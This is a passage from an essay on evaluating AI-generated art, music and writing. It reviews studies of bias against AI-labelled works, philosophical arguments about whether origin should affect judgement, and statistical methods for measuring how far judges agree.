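The effects varied widely between studies, and De Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that it was stronger among older participants, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij takes the age difference as a sign of a generational shift. It might equally be that people grow warier of new technology as they age, and experiments done within a few years of one another cannot separate the two explanations.

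The pooled figures also combine experiments that compared AI-labelled art with human-labelled art and experiments that compared it with unlabelled art. As the poetry readers showed, people who see no label may already suspect a machine, so the second comparison can understate the difference that a human label makes. But Dolan quotes De Rooij's concern that many experiments presented the AI as an independent artist, when real artists mostly use it as a material. That framing may have provoked a stronger reaction than an accurate gallery caption would.

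### Music

Listeners have reacted less consistently than readers or viewers. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews the earlier experiments. Philippe Pasquier and colleagues (2016) recorded musicians playing string quartet pieces by people and by computers, and found that what they told listeners about the composer had no significant effect. Zlatkov and colleagues (2023) found no systematic bias in an experiment with contemporary pop either.

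Daniel Shank and colleagues (2023) found that listeners liked classical excerpts less when they thought an AI had composed them, but that the label made no difference to how much they liked electronic music. Shank's team suggested that electronic music already sounds like AI. If so, the label would add little to what listeners already suspected.

Stammer and colleagues tested this more broadly with 76 pieces in 15 styles, from bossa nova to doom metal, all generated by the programs Suno and Stable Audio. They played 18 excerpts to each of 178 people. They told one group that an AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told the third group that some pieces were by people and some by AI, and asked them to guess which were which.

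On a five-point scale, the pieces averaged 3.18 when presented as soundtracks, 2.88 when presented as AI music and 2.87 in the group that had to guess. The gap did not vary detectably by genre, so the experiment did not confirm Shank's result. The instructions had made the guessing group suspicious, so it was not a neutral baseline.

The difference of 0.30 is less certain than it looks. Stammer and colleagues first compared the songs' average ratings and found a highly significant difference. But the same people rated every song in a group, so a few generous listeners could have raised all the scores in that group. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between listeners and for their attitudes and personality, reduced the gap to 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.43.

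They conclude that listeners' attitudes to AI largely explain the original difference. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the interval still includes a sizeable penalty. They also measured those attitudes after the listening, when the label could already have affected them. The word "soundtrack" is also a problem, because it only implies a human composer and might bring film scenes to mind.

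The choice of program affected ratings more than the label did. Listeners rated Suno's pieces 0.59 points above Stable Audio's, nearly three times the adjusted gap between the labels. A label effect of this size could reverse the result of a close contest between a person and a machine, but would not hide a large difference in quality.

### When a study finds no effect

Todasco and Cesare appear to contradict the ChatGPT experiments. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two uplifting summer stories of about 200 words each. Each reader saw one story, either credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or to Claude, or with no author named. Scores averaged across four ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not statistically significant.

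Readers had certainly noticed the label, since they guessed that J. Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on the story and Claude about six. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge guesses. But with 77 people in one group and 83 in the other, the ratings varied too much to measure a small penalty.

The uncertainty in the gap between two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people is

standard error = σ√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) = 1.42 × √(1/77 + 1/83) ≈ 0.22.

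The 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the observed gap of 0.20, runs from −0.24 to 0.64. It contains both zero and the 0.29-point gap that a 6.2% penalty would produce, so the two sets of results are compatible.

An organiser can work out in advance how many judges a label test will need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *δ* with a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, each group needs about

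*n* = 15.7 × (σ/*δ*)²

people. Halving the gap quadruples the number. The table applies this with a σ of 1.42 and also shows how a test with 80 people per group, roughly the size of Todasco and Cesare's, would do.

| True gap on a seven-point scale | People needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 80 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 48 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 127 | 60% |
| 0.29 (a 6.2% penalty) | 370 | 26% |
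| 0.20 | 790 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 3,170 | 7% |

If the true penalty was 6.2%, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they could detect only medium-sized effects and that a small penalty may exist. They also write that their study suggests labels "do not diminish audience evaluations", but the study cannot show that.

The ChatGPT pieces about the moon landing and the Mona Lisa are better evidence that the label effect can be absent. The difference in enjoyment between the labels was almost exactly zero, and with 1,383 readers the 95% interval reaches only about 0.1 standard deviations either way, which rules out a penalty of 0.2 in that experiment. Perhaps readers cared less about the author because they knew the subjects from history, or perhaps ChatGPT benefited from being new in early 2023. The label effect seems to vary with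 the material, so an organiser should not subtract the 6.2% average from every AI-labelled score.

The average label effect can also be near zero when readers react in opposite ways. In Todasco and Cesare's data, readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story if it carried Claude's name, while the gap disappeared among those with a high opinion. Their figures imply a difference of about one point for a reader whose opinion of AI was one standard deviation below average. A panel of sceptics and a panel of enthusiasts could therefore give contradictory results for the same story.

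Excluding judges who forget the label can also distort the comparison. Of the 300 people recruited, 43 could not say who had written the story, and Todasco and Cesare dropped them, as planned. Among those who read one of the stories under J. Taylor's name, 27% failed this check, compared with 12% in the other groups. If the people who forget differ from those who remember, the remaining groups are no longer a fair random split. It is safer to report the result for everyone as well as for those who passed.

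The experiment also used only two stories from one model. The ChatGPT experiments used between three and eight texts each, which together make a better but still narrow sample of creative writing.

### The missing expert judges

Nearly all of this evidence comes from lay judges. Raj and colleagues, Haverals and Martin, and Todasco and Cesare all recruited through Prolific. The Queneau readers were unusually well educated, with 43% holding a master's degree or a doctorate, and three quarters regularly read fiction, but this does not make them editors or critics.

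Stammer and colleagues cite only a few results for trained judges, all from music. Déguernel and colleagues (2022) found signs of bias against AI among people who play Irish traditional music. Tubadji and colleagues (2021) had people rate the same pieces before and after learning who had composed them, and the experts were more critical of the AI pieces than the non-experts were. Since the judges rated each piece twice, some may have changed their scores because they thought they were supposed to. But in Ansani and colleagues' (2024) experiment on piano playing, the label affected people with and without musical expertise alike.

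Nobody can say with confidence whether a label would affect a prize jury or a panel of novelists more than it affects the public. Experts can judge more from the work itself, so the label might matter less to them. But their livelihoods and professional pride are at stake, so they could also react more strongly. An organiser whose expert ratings were all collected with labels therefore cannot correct them by using the penalty measured among lay readers.

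One reason for the gap is cost, since a test of a 6.2% penalty with one text per judge needs about 740 people. A better design for experts is to give each of them many works, half under each label, and to swap the labels for half the panel so that every work appears equally often under both. If *J* judges each rate *k* works under each label, the standard error of the average gap is

√[(*τ*² + 2*s*²/*k*)/*J*],

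where *s* is the scatter in one judge's ratings and *τ* measures how much the label effect differs from judge to judge. Taking 1.2 points for *s* and 0.5 for *τ* as plausible guesses, 50 experts who each rate 20 works would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.29. The 28 writers in the MFA experiment, rating as many works each, could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.39.

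## Deciding whether a label effect is an error

An organiser who has measured a label effect still has to decide whether it is an error. If readers score a poem 0.3 points lower after learning that a program wrote it, the organiser can treat the difference as prejudice and correct for it, or accept it as part of a fair verdict.

Those who call a label effect prejudice can point out that the words are the same under either label, and that many judges admit they could not have guessed the maker. Others can reply that the effect is sound judgement, because a true label is information that good judges use. For example, a spectator who learns that a marathon winner took the underground for part of the course will think less of the run, although the time is the same.

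### What judges infer about effort

In 2004 Justin Kruger and three colleagues tested whether people use effort as a guide to quality. They told some readers that a poem had taken four hours to write and others that it had taken 18. The second group rated it higher and thought a magazine would pay more for it. Viewers of two abstract paintings tended to prefer whichever they believed had taken 26 hours rather than four, and self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did. In a third experiment, with medieval arms and armour, the stated hours mattered more when the picture was blurred. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003) concluded from this work that people probably overrate difficult high culture and underrate *Seinfeld*.

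The poem result is less well supported than the painting result. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a team in 2023 reproduced the painting result but not the poem result, and got mixed results when it tested the poem again.

What people infer from effort also depends on which idea about art they have in mind. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some people with the idea that good art takes effort and others with the idea that it takes talent. Only those prompted with effort inferred quality from long hours. Both ideas are old, and Emanuele Arielli describes one tradition that admires apparent ease as a mark of genius and a Romantic one that admires the artist's inner struggle. A judge who admires ease has no obvious reason to object that a program wrote a sonnet in seconds.

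Todasco and Cesare found that labels change how much effort readers think went into a story. A reader who infers that a program wrote a poem quickly will usually be right. The dispute is about whether the time spent writing a poem makes it better.

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) investigated why people rate pictures lower when they are labelled as AI-made. They showed 149 people the same 30 images from the AI art site Artbreeder, labelling each image "human-created" or "AI-created" at random for each person. The AI label slightly lowered ratings for liking and beauty (by 0.17 and 0.22 standard deviations) and lowered ratings for profundity and worth much more (by 0.47 and 0.61).

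In a second study, 148 other people also rated how much emotion, story and personal meaning they found in each picture, and how much effort and time they thought it had taken. The AI label lowered all five ratings. Bellaiche and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts liking from the label and the other ratings. Each extra point of perceived effort went with 0.23 more points of liking under a human label and 0.11 more under an AI label. But each extra point for story went with a larger increase in liking under an AI label (0.23) than under a human one (0.14).

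The model has a curious implication. Take two pictures with the same scores for emotion and meaning, and a 3 out of 5 for both effort and story. The predicted advantage of the human label is

−0.28 + (0.12 × 3) − (0.09 × 3) = −0.19,

so viewers would like the AI-labelled picture slightly *more*. The overall penalty on liking therefore goes along with viewers finding less in the AI-labelled pictures. Perhaps the label discouraged them from looking for a story or a feeling. Or perhaps people who had taken against a picture simply marked it down on everything. The same person gave all the ratings in one sitting, and nobody varied the effort experimentally, as Kruger's team had, so these data cannot decide between the two.

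Bellaiche and colleagues also suggest that people may use effort as a guide only when judging human work. But in their own data, the link with effort was weaker under the AI label but still present, and Todasco and Cesare found that readers who believed Claude had written a story enjoyed it more if they thought it had taken more effort. In the experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, videos of robots making the pictures reduced the bias, so people may give a machine credit for work they can see it doing.

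### Beliefs about creativity, and the picture next door

In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues report four experiments with 1,708 people, in which the same artwork appealed less when it was labelled as AI-made. Chen and colleagues, reviewing this literature, note that an AI label reduced perceived creativity and awe, especially among people who believe that only humans can be creative. Millet's team describes AI art as a threat to a worldview in which humans are special, which suggests that people rate it lower to defend that worldview.

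That reading is plausible, but the link with belief does not establish it. Someone who takes "creative" to mean something like "made with an intention to express" may give a program's picture a low creativity score because of that definition, without feeling threatened. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an experiment that raises or lowers the threat without changing how people define "creative".

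Some evidence suggests that the penalty is more than a gut reaction. In *Where does the bias begin?*, it was 0.11 when viewers processed pictures automatically (roughly, a first impression) and 0.45 when they processed them in a controlled way (roughly, a considered one). That gives some support to defenders of the penalty, though people also use reflection to find excuses. The penalty shrank when viewers received cues that helped them interpret the pictures. A hint about a picture's meaning should not have satisfied a viewer who objected that nobody had made it, so part of the penalty probably came from not trying to interpret the picture.

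Another part of a label effect depends on what else the judge has seen. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. In the first, 119 people each rated 28 images, half labelled as human-made and half as AI-made, and gave the AI-labelled ones lower marks for everything, even brightness. In the second, nobody saw both labels. People who saw only AI labels still gave lower marks for skill and expense than people who saw no labels, but differences on qualities such as colour and complexity were no longer significant.

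In the fifth experiment, 709 Americans saw two images, the second always labelled as human work. They rated the second image's creativity at 5.14 on average when the first was labelled as AI work and 4.95 when the first was labelled as human work. In both cases they thought the second image had taken about 31 hours to make, so they had not inferred extra effort. Horton and colleagues present this as good news for artists, whose work may gain from the comparison. For an evaluator, it is an error under any theory of art, because the second image and its stated maker were the same in both cases and only the first image's label differed.

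The contrast can account for a large share of a measured label effect. In the fourth experiment, a painting scored 4.85 with a human label after an AI-labelled one, and 4.24 with an AI label after a human-labelled one. With a human label after another human-labelled painting, it scored 4.62, so 0.23 of the 0.61-point gap came from the comparison. Showing each expert works under both labels requires fewer experts but allows this error. An organiser who does so should at least compare the experts' first ratings across labels, since those were given before any contrast could arise.

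### A sonnet about grief

People also mark down human work because of its origin. Bellaiche and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Newman and Bloom in which people preferred pictures labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. Philosophers had already argued for decades about whether people should prefer originals, and their arguments apply fairly well to machines.

To test them on one case, suppose a language model and a bereaved poet each write the same sonnet, word for word. Its speaker still lays two places at the table months after a brother's death.

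On one view, only what a reader can perceive in the work counts towards its aesthetic value. Alfred Lessing defended a version of this view in an essay in *The Forger's Art* (Dutton, 1983). Experts in the 1930s had hailed *The Disciples at Emmaus* as a Vermeer, but Han van Meegeren had forged it. Lessing held that the discovery did not make the painting any less beautiful. It lacked Vermeer's originality, but that is a fact about its place in history. By the same reasoning, a reader who praises the poet's sonnet and dismisses the model's is responding to the name, because the two sonnets scan equally well and the image of the second plate is equally good in both.

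There are good reasons to hold this view. Readers admire anonymous ballads without knowing who made them, and the speaker of a poem need not be its author. A poet who never had a brother could have written the sonnet, and few readers who learned this would regret having cried over it. It is harder to explain, on this view, why someone who took comfort from the poem because they believed a fellow mourner wrote it might feel cheated on learning the truth.

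In his 1979 essay *Artistic Crimes*, Denis Dutton argues that a work of art is the end product of a performance, and that appreciating it partly means understanding what somebody achieved. He therefore rejects the inference that, because a forgery looks the same after it is exposed, critics who praised it must have done so for the wrong reasons. He gives the example of a listener who is dazzled by a pianist's speed on a recording and then learns that engineers sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but the pianist did not play at the speed the listener admired.

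In the sonnet's case, Dutton's argument means that the poet turned a loss into fourteen lines and the model did not, because it had lost nobody. The model's sonnet doesn't necessarily deserve a low mark for that. Dutton contrasts correctly represented performances with misrepresented ones, so an honestly labelled machine poem is not a forgery. Readers learn from the label which achievement to assess. A contributor to the blog Philosophy of the Arts (2008) could see no achievement in a machine's output, but also quoted the artist Sol LeWitt's remark that in conceptual art "the idea becomes the machine that makes the art". On LeWitt's account, there can be an achievement, and it belongs to whoever devised the process.

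Kendall Walton (1970), in *Categories of Art*, agrees that we perceive aesthetic qualities, but argues that what we perceive depends on the category in which we place the work. Some features are standard for a category, as flatness is for paintings, and we hardly notice them. Others, such as a painting's colours, are variable, and these make the work expressive. Contra-standard features, such as a lump sticking out of the canvas, tend to disqualify a work from the category. Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces that bulge in different ways. Picasso's flat version would look "cold, stark, lifeless" to these people (reprinted in Futility Closet, *Modes of Expression*, 2020).

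A poet today can write about grief in any form, so choosing a strictly rhymed sonnet might suggest the restraint of someone determined not to break down. If a model rhymes unless told otherwise, its strict rhyme doesn't express restraint. (Davis could recognise most of ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets by their rhyme scheme.) A reader who knows that a model wrote the poem and finds it less restrained may therefore be perceiving it more accurately, not just thinking worse of it.

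It is hard to say which category is correct. Walton's considerations include how many of the work's features are standard for the category, whether the work seems better when perceived in it, what the maker intended and whether the maker's society recognised the category. For the model's sonnet, these support different categories. The sonnet may seem better as a poet's work, but "AI poem" is by now a familiar category, and the relevant intention might be the user's or nobody's. The Aesthetics Today blog post *Are there correct categories for perception of art?* (2014) calls the idea of objectivity through correct categories a fallacy. Ksenija Savcic (2025) defends the idea, and argues that pictures by the art program AICAN lack the external properties needed to categorise them correctly, so nobody can evaluate them in the same way as human artworks. The model's sonnet suggests a weaker conclusion,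 that a poem's origin can change what it expresses, but we cannot always tell how from its origin.

Nelson Goodman's essay on the perfect forgery, also in *The Forger's Art*, comes from his book *Languages of Art* (1968). He argues that there can be an aesthetic difference between a Rembrandt and a copy that he cannot tell from it by looking, because he may learn to tell them apart later. Knowing that one is a copy gives him a reason to look for differences now and trains his eye. Once scholars had grouped van Meegeren's fakes together, even lay people could see that they were not Vermeers.

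This explains well how Russell's skilled readers came to recognise AI articles, but it applies poorly to the two sonnets. Goodman held that a poem, unlike a painting, cannot be faked, since any copy with the right words in the right order is the poem. The reader therefore has no hidden difference to discover. The AI label could still send a reader to the model's other elegies. If the second plate turned up repeatedly there, the reader would learn something about the model's range. Goodman's argument therefore supports looking again after reading the label, but not deducting points before doing so.

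### When origin should count

An evaluator does not have to settle this argument, because the positions are mostly about different questions. Whether a label effect is an error depends on the claim that the ratings have to support.

| Claim | Should the judges' knowledge of the maker count? | What a label effect means |
|---|---|---|
| The sonnet is clear, well paced and metrically sound | No | An error |
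| The model can write sonnets as good as published poets' | No | An error |
| Readers of a magazine that labels AI work will like it | Yes, since they will see the label | Part of the answer |
| Writing it was an achievement | Yes | A response to evidence |
| It sincerely expresses grief, or tells the reader about someone's grief | Yes | A response to evidence |

The judges don't need to know who wrote, chose and edited the sonnet, but the organiser must know this to support a claim about what the model can do.

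A judge might object that the label is useful even for craft. Reading is unreliable, and if poems by models have usually been worse than poems by poets, a sensible person will take that into account. The objection is correct about sensible people. In the simplest version, such a judge gives the rating

*r* = *wx* + (1 − *w*)*m*,

where *x* is the impression the poem made, *m* is the standard the judge expects of that kind of maker, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is how far the judge trusts the impression. If the impression is 5, *w* is 0.6 and the judge expects 5 from poets and 4 from models, the sonnet gets 5.0 under one label and 4.6 under the other. When the work is hard to judge, *w* falls and the label matters more, which would also explain why the stated hours counted for more when Kruger's armour was blurred.

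Judges who mix in what they already believed about the model still ruin the test, because the organiser wants to find out how good its poems are. If a new model's poems truly average 5, the panel will report 4.6, however many judges it has. Ratings should reflect only the poems, and anyone who wants to can combine them with the model's reputation afterwards.

Judges can also err when a work's origin is relevant. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded that a machine's sonnet come from emotions it had felt, which is relevant if the claim is that the poem is sincere. But "written by a person" is weak evidence that the poet felt anything, or had a brother, so it justifies less extra credit than "written by his sister". Judgements of achievement can also shift for bad reasons. In the last experiment by Horton and colleagues, 527 people saw a painting credited to an artist working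 with an AI program. They attributed 54% of the work to the artist if they had just seen an AI-labelled painting, and 37% if they had just seen a human-labelled one.

### Asking about craft and value separately

Many common rating scales mix the two kinds of claim. "How skilful is this?" can refer to the poem or to the poet. "How much is it worth?" may ask for a forecast of the price, and *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* points out that AI can produce countless variations with hardly any effort, so a low estimate might be reasonable. "Creative" is even more ambiguous. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes a study in which people found work less deep and authentic, but more original, the more AI was said to have contributed. Those opposite effects could cancel out if the ratings were averaged.

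Craft items should therefore be about the text. For the grief sonnet, an organiser could ask how well the rhythm suits the sense, how clear the central image is and how well the ending follows from what comes before. Value items should mention the maker. Here the organiser could ask how impressive it is that this author wrote the poem, how sincere the poem is and how much it feels like hearing from someone who has lost a brother.

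Careful wording may not be enough, since Raj and colleagues found much the same penalty whether they asked about objective quality or artistry. A safer design has judges answer the craft items on a first page, which they cannot go back to, and reveals the maker before the value items on the second. Telling half the judges who the maker is before they start reading also lets researchers measure how much the label distorts the craft ratings. The figures below are invented.

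| When judges learn the maker | Craft: told a poet | Craft: told an AI | Value: told a poet | Value: told an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| After the craft page | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

The 0.3-point gap in craft in the first row is an error, since the words were identical. The judges in the second row had not yet seen a label, so their ratings have no such gap, and their 4.8 is the figure to use for a claim about what the model can do. The 0.8-point gap in value should not be "corrected", because it shows how much origin matters to these readers when they ask about achievement and sincerity. But only judges given the true label can assess the value of this particular sonnet, which they rated 4.3, because the others were reasoning from a false premise.

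The method can itself distort the ratings. Bellaiche and colleagues warn that asking about unusual attributes may change how people respond to a work, and three questions about rhythm and imagery could make anyone read a poem about grief with less feeling. Judges who have just praised the craft may also keep their value ratings high to be consistent, which would make the second gap too small. A third group that sees the label from the start and answers only the value items would show how much the craft page had affected the other judges' value ratings.

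The label may also be too crude for questions about a work's value. Suppose a man whose brother has died describes his loss to a model, rejects thirty drafts and keeps the one that sounds right. The label "written by an AI" is accurate about the wording, but it misleads judges about the grief behind it. The organiser should tell the judges what the man and the model each did, and ask about each contribution separately.

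## Measuring how far judges agree

A panel's average rating for the craft of a sonnet can hide wide disagreement. If the judges disagree about which sonnets are better, the differences between the averages may be mostly noise, and another panel would rank the sonnets differently. Readers can therefore learn little from an average unless the organiser also reports how far the judges agreed.

### Agreement beyond chance

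The simplest measure is the percentage of works on which two judges give the same verdict, but it overstates agreement when both judges approve most works. Suppose two judges each approve 70 of 100 poems. If they chose at random, they would both approve about 49 poems (0.7 × 0.7) and both reject about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on about 58. If they actually agree on 62, that is only about 4 more than expected by chance.

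Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.62 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.10.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two judges, and weighted kappa gives partial credit when judges are only a point or so apart. *iRULER* (2026), which describes an AI tool for scoring drafts, follows a common convention that calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Whether a moderate kappa is good enough depends on the purpose, and for some purposes it may be useless.

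Kappa can also be low when judges agree on almost everything. If two judges each approve 95% of the poems and agree on 91%, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.05. In *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories that AI models stitch together from random fragments of text, annotators had raw agreement rates of 67% to 97% but low chance-corrected scores, because one answer was much more common than the other. When answers are this uneven, judges have few chances to show whether they can tell good from bad, so the organiser should report the raw agreement rate and the share of "yes" answers along with kappa.

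### The reliability of an average

For ratings on a scale, the usual measure is reliability. In the formula *r* = *q* + *b* + *e*, the reliability of a single judge is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the works:

*ρ*₁ = var(*q*)/[var(*q*) + var(*e*)].

This is also the correlation we would expect between two judges' ratings of the same works. Researchers usually estimate it with a statistic called the intraclass correlation. Because averaging reduces noise, reliability rises with the number of judges, *k*. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

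*ρ*ₖ = *kρ*₁/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*₁].

With a single-judge reliability of 0.3, ten judges reach 3/3.7, or about 0.81.

| Reliability of one judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | 30 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

*The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) used ratings of 2,748 clips of AI-generated music, each rated by five of 14 music experts. The average of five judges' ratings reaches a reliability of 0.8 only if a single judge's reliability is at least 0.44. The reliability needed depends on the claim. A prize for a single clip depends entirely on that clip's average, but a lower reliability can be enough to compare two programs over hundreds of clips, because errors on individual clips largely cancel out.

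The formula accounts only for noise. A bias that lowers every rating equally leaves the reliability unchanged, but if the judges take a point off only the works that look machine-made, the reliability rises. Suppose a machine wrote half the poems in a set, the two halves are equally good, and every judge takes a point off each of the machine's poems. If var(*q*) is 0.3 and var(*e*) is 0.7, this shared deduction adds 0.25 to the variance that the judges have in common. It raises one judge's reliability from 0.30 to 0.44, and that of ten judges from 0.81 to 0.89.

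Competitions for human musicians can have the same problem. Burgoyne and Koops (2021), in *We are Not Groupies⋯ We are Band Aids*, cite several studies of whether the order of performance biases jurors at the Queen Elisabeth Competition. Jurors who sit in the same hall hear the players in the same order, so the order can bias them all in the same way, and measuring their agreement won't detect it. Giving each judge a different random order, which is easy with recordings, turns this shared bias into random differences between judges.

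Agreement among model judges needs the same caution. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), two trained human raters scored 431 stories by people and AI models, with reliabilities of 0.62 to 0.90. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated the same stories with reliabilities of 0.86 to 0.94 across all qualities. The models may have applied the criteria more consistently than the people, or they may share preferences because they were trained on similar text.

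### Amabile's consensual assessment technique

In the early 1980s the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed a procedure that uses agreement among experts to decide whether creativity ratings are worth using. *Evaluating digital poetry* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2016) summarises how researchers now apply it. The organiser recruits judges with experience of the art form. Each judge rates every work independently, without knowing who made it, on a numerical scale with at least three points. The organiser doesn't define creativity for the judges or ask them to explain their ratings. The judges rate the works relative to one another, with the most creative in the set at the top of the scale and the least creative at the bottom.

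Finally, the organiser calculates the reliability of the panel's ratings and treats 0.7 or more as good. Expert panels generally reach 0.7 to 0.9. Panels have ranged from two to 40 judges, with an average of just over ten. Experts are the main expense, but novices are an imperfect substitute even for familiar kinds of writing. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) found a correlation of 0.71 between expert and novice ratings of students' short fiction.

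People can often recognise a quality that is hard to put into words, which is a reason to let judges rate creativity without defining it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, identified concepts, such as "comic voice", that AI models apparently cannot convey to one another in a written prompt. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of them. A more serious objection to Amabile's method than its lack of a definition is that experts can agree and be wrong. Its defenders can answer that creativity is whatever the experts in a field recognise as creative, but then the method cannot detect a prejudice that the whole field shares. The method is also limited because judges rate works relative to one another. A poem that scores 5 in a weak set might score 2 in a strong one, so a claim that a program writes as well as published poets requires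 their work in the set.

Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins adapted the technique in 2007 to judge computer-composed chorale melodies. They asked music researchers and students how successful each melody was, rather than how creative, and told them what to consider. According to Lamb and colleagues, two judges' ratings correlated at 0.65 on average across 28 melodies. By the Spearman-Brown formula, five such judges would have a reliability of 0.90.

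Lamb's own team found less agreement on poetry. Seven graduate students in experimental digital media rated the creativity of 30 poems from 1 to 5, reading them in random order. Computers had written or helped to write all of the poems. The intraclass correlation was 0.18, which the team describes as far below the standard of 0.7 to 0.9.

That comparison is too harsh, because the standard applies to the average of a whole panel's ratings, while 0.18 is almost certainly the figure for a single judge. When the team shuffled the ratings at random, the statistic varied with a standard deviation of 0.04, as expected for a single-judge figure with seven judges and 30 poems. A figure for the panel average would have varied about seven times as much. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.18 for one judge corresponds to 0.61 for the average of seven and to more than 0.7 for the average of eleven, so the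 panel was too small for its purpose, but its ratings were far from worthless.

The judges agreed much more about the seven highest-rated and seven lowest-rated poems, where the correlation was 0.73. Selecting the extremes automatically raises the correlation, because it widens the gaps between the poems. But the poems' average scores imply that the correlation would have risen only to about 0.37 if the judges had disagreed as much about these poems as about the rest.

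One of the low-scoring poems, which a program had assembled from tweets, received a 1 from one judge and a 5 from another. The judge who gave it a 1 found it random and meaningless, while the other wrote a long interpretation of it as an attack on contemporary culture. Lamb and colleagues looked for factions among the judges and found none. They suspect that digital poetry is too new and varied for experts to share a standard, whereas chorales follow well-established rules.

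### A checklist for short stories

Clearer criteria might improve agreement. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) used expert judges, as Amabile did, but gave them a checklist. With help from eight creative-writing experts, they turned the four headings of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a standard psychological test, into 14 yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the story works on both the surface and subtext levels, and another asks whether its world is believable to the senses.

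Ten other experts, including professors, literary agents and writers with MFAs, applied the questions to 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote twelve from one-sentence summaries of the magazine's plots. Three experts judged each story.

The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. These pass rates are dated because all three models are long obsolete, but the experts' agreement is still instructive. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 on individual questions and averaged 0.41, while the experts' counts of the tests each story passed correlated at 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues take these figures as confirmation that the test is valid.

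But most of this agreement seems to be about the sources rather than the individual stories. Imagine experts who cannot tell one GPT-4 story from another and simply pass each one at GPT-4's average rate for that question, and who treat the other three sources in the same way. Their expected kappa is

*κ* = var(*p*)/[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)],

where *p* is a source's pass rate and *p̄* is the mean of the four. On the question about subtext, the rates were 89% for *The New Yorker* and 11%, 6% and 3% for the models, which gives a kappa of 0.65. The real experts' figure was 0.66. Over all 14 questions, the imaginary experts average 0.40 and the real ones 0.41. The clearest exception is originality of theme, where the real experts reached 0.66 and the imaginary ones only 0.43.

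The checklist therefore separated *The New Yorker*'s stories from those of the 2023 models, but there is little evidence that it could rank stories of similar quality. When the experts guessed each story's origin, they attributed more than 80% of the stories by the two GPT models to AI, so a shared dislike of recognisable AI prose may also have raised kappa. As models' stories get closer to the human ones, agreement on the same checklist should fall, even if the experts are just as careful.

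Discarding the questions on which judges disagree also has a drawback, since it can remove important criteria. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark that uses a model judge, kept only those of the 14 tests that had a kappa of at least 0.4 and that its model judge could handle. At most six can qualify. The excluded tests include character development and narrative pacing, which few editors would ignore when choosing a story.

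### Four musicians and fifty reels

Averages and kappas do not explain why judges disagree. The AI Music Generation Challenge, which Bob Sturm of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm helped to start in 2020, is more informative because the judges' comments survive. *AI Music Generation Challenge 2020* (Joint Conference on AI Music Creativity, 2020), the call for entries to the first round, asked for programs that wrote plausible Irish double jigs in the style of a collection from 1907. The judges were four experts in Irish music. They gave first prize to a tune by the program folk-rnn and called one tune from the 1907 collection very poor, according to *Statistical evaluation of abc-formatted music at the levels of items and corpora* (2023).

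*The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021* (Sturm, 2022) describes the second round, which was for a Swedish dance, the slängpolska. The five judges, all professional musicians, knew that computers had generated every tune but not which system had made which. A dislike of machine music could have lowered all the scores, but it could not easily have favoured one system over another.

The third round, in 2022, was for reels. *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2022* (Sturm, 2023) reports that five systems each supplied 1,000 tunes. The judges received ten from each, one that the system's makers had chosen and nine that the organisers drew at random. The four judges first worked alone, rejecting tunes for plagiarism or for an uncharacteristic rhythm or mode, and scoring the rest for structure and melody. Then they met for about an hour to award prizes.

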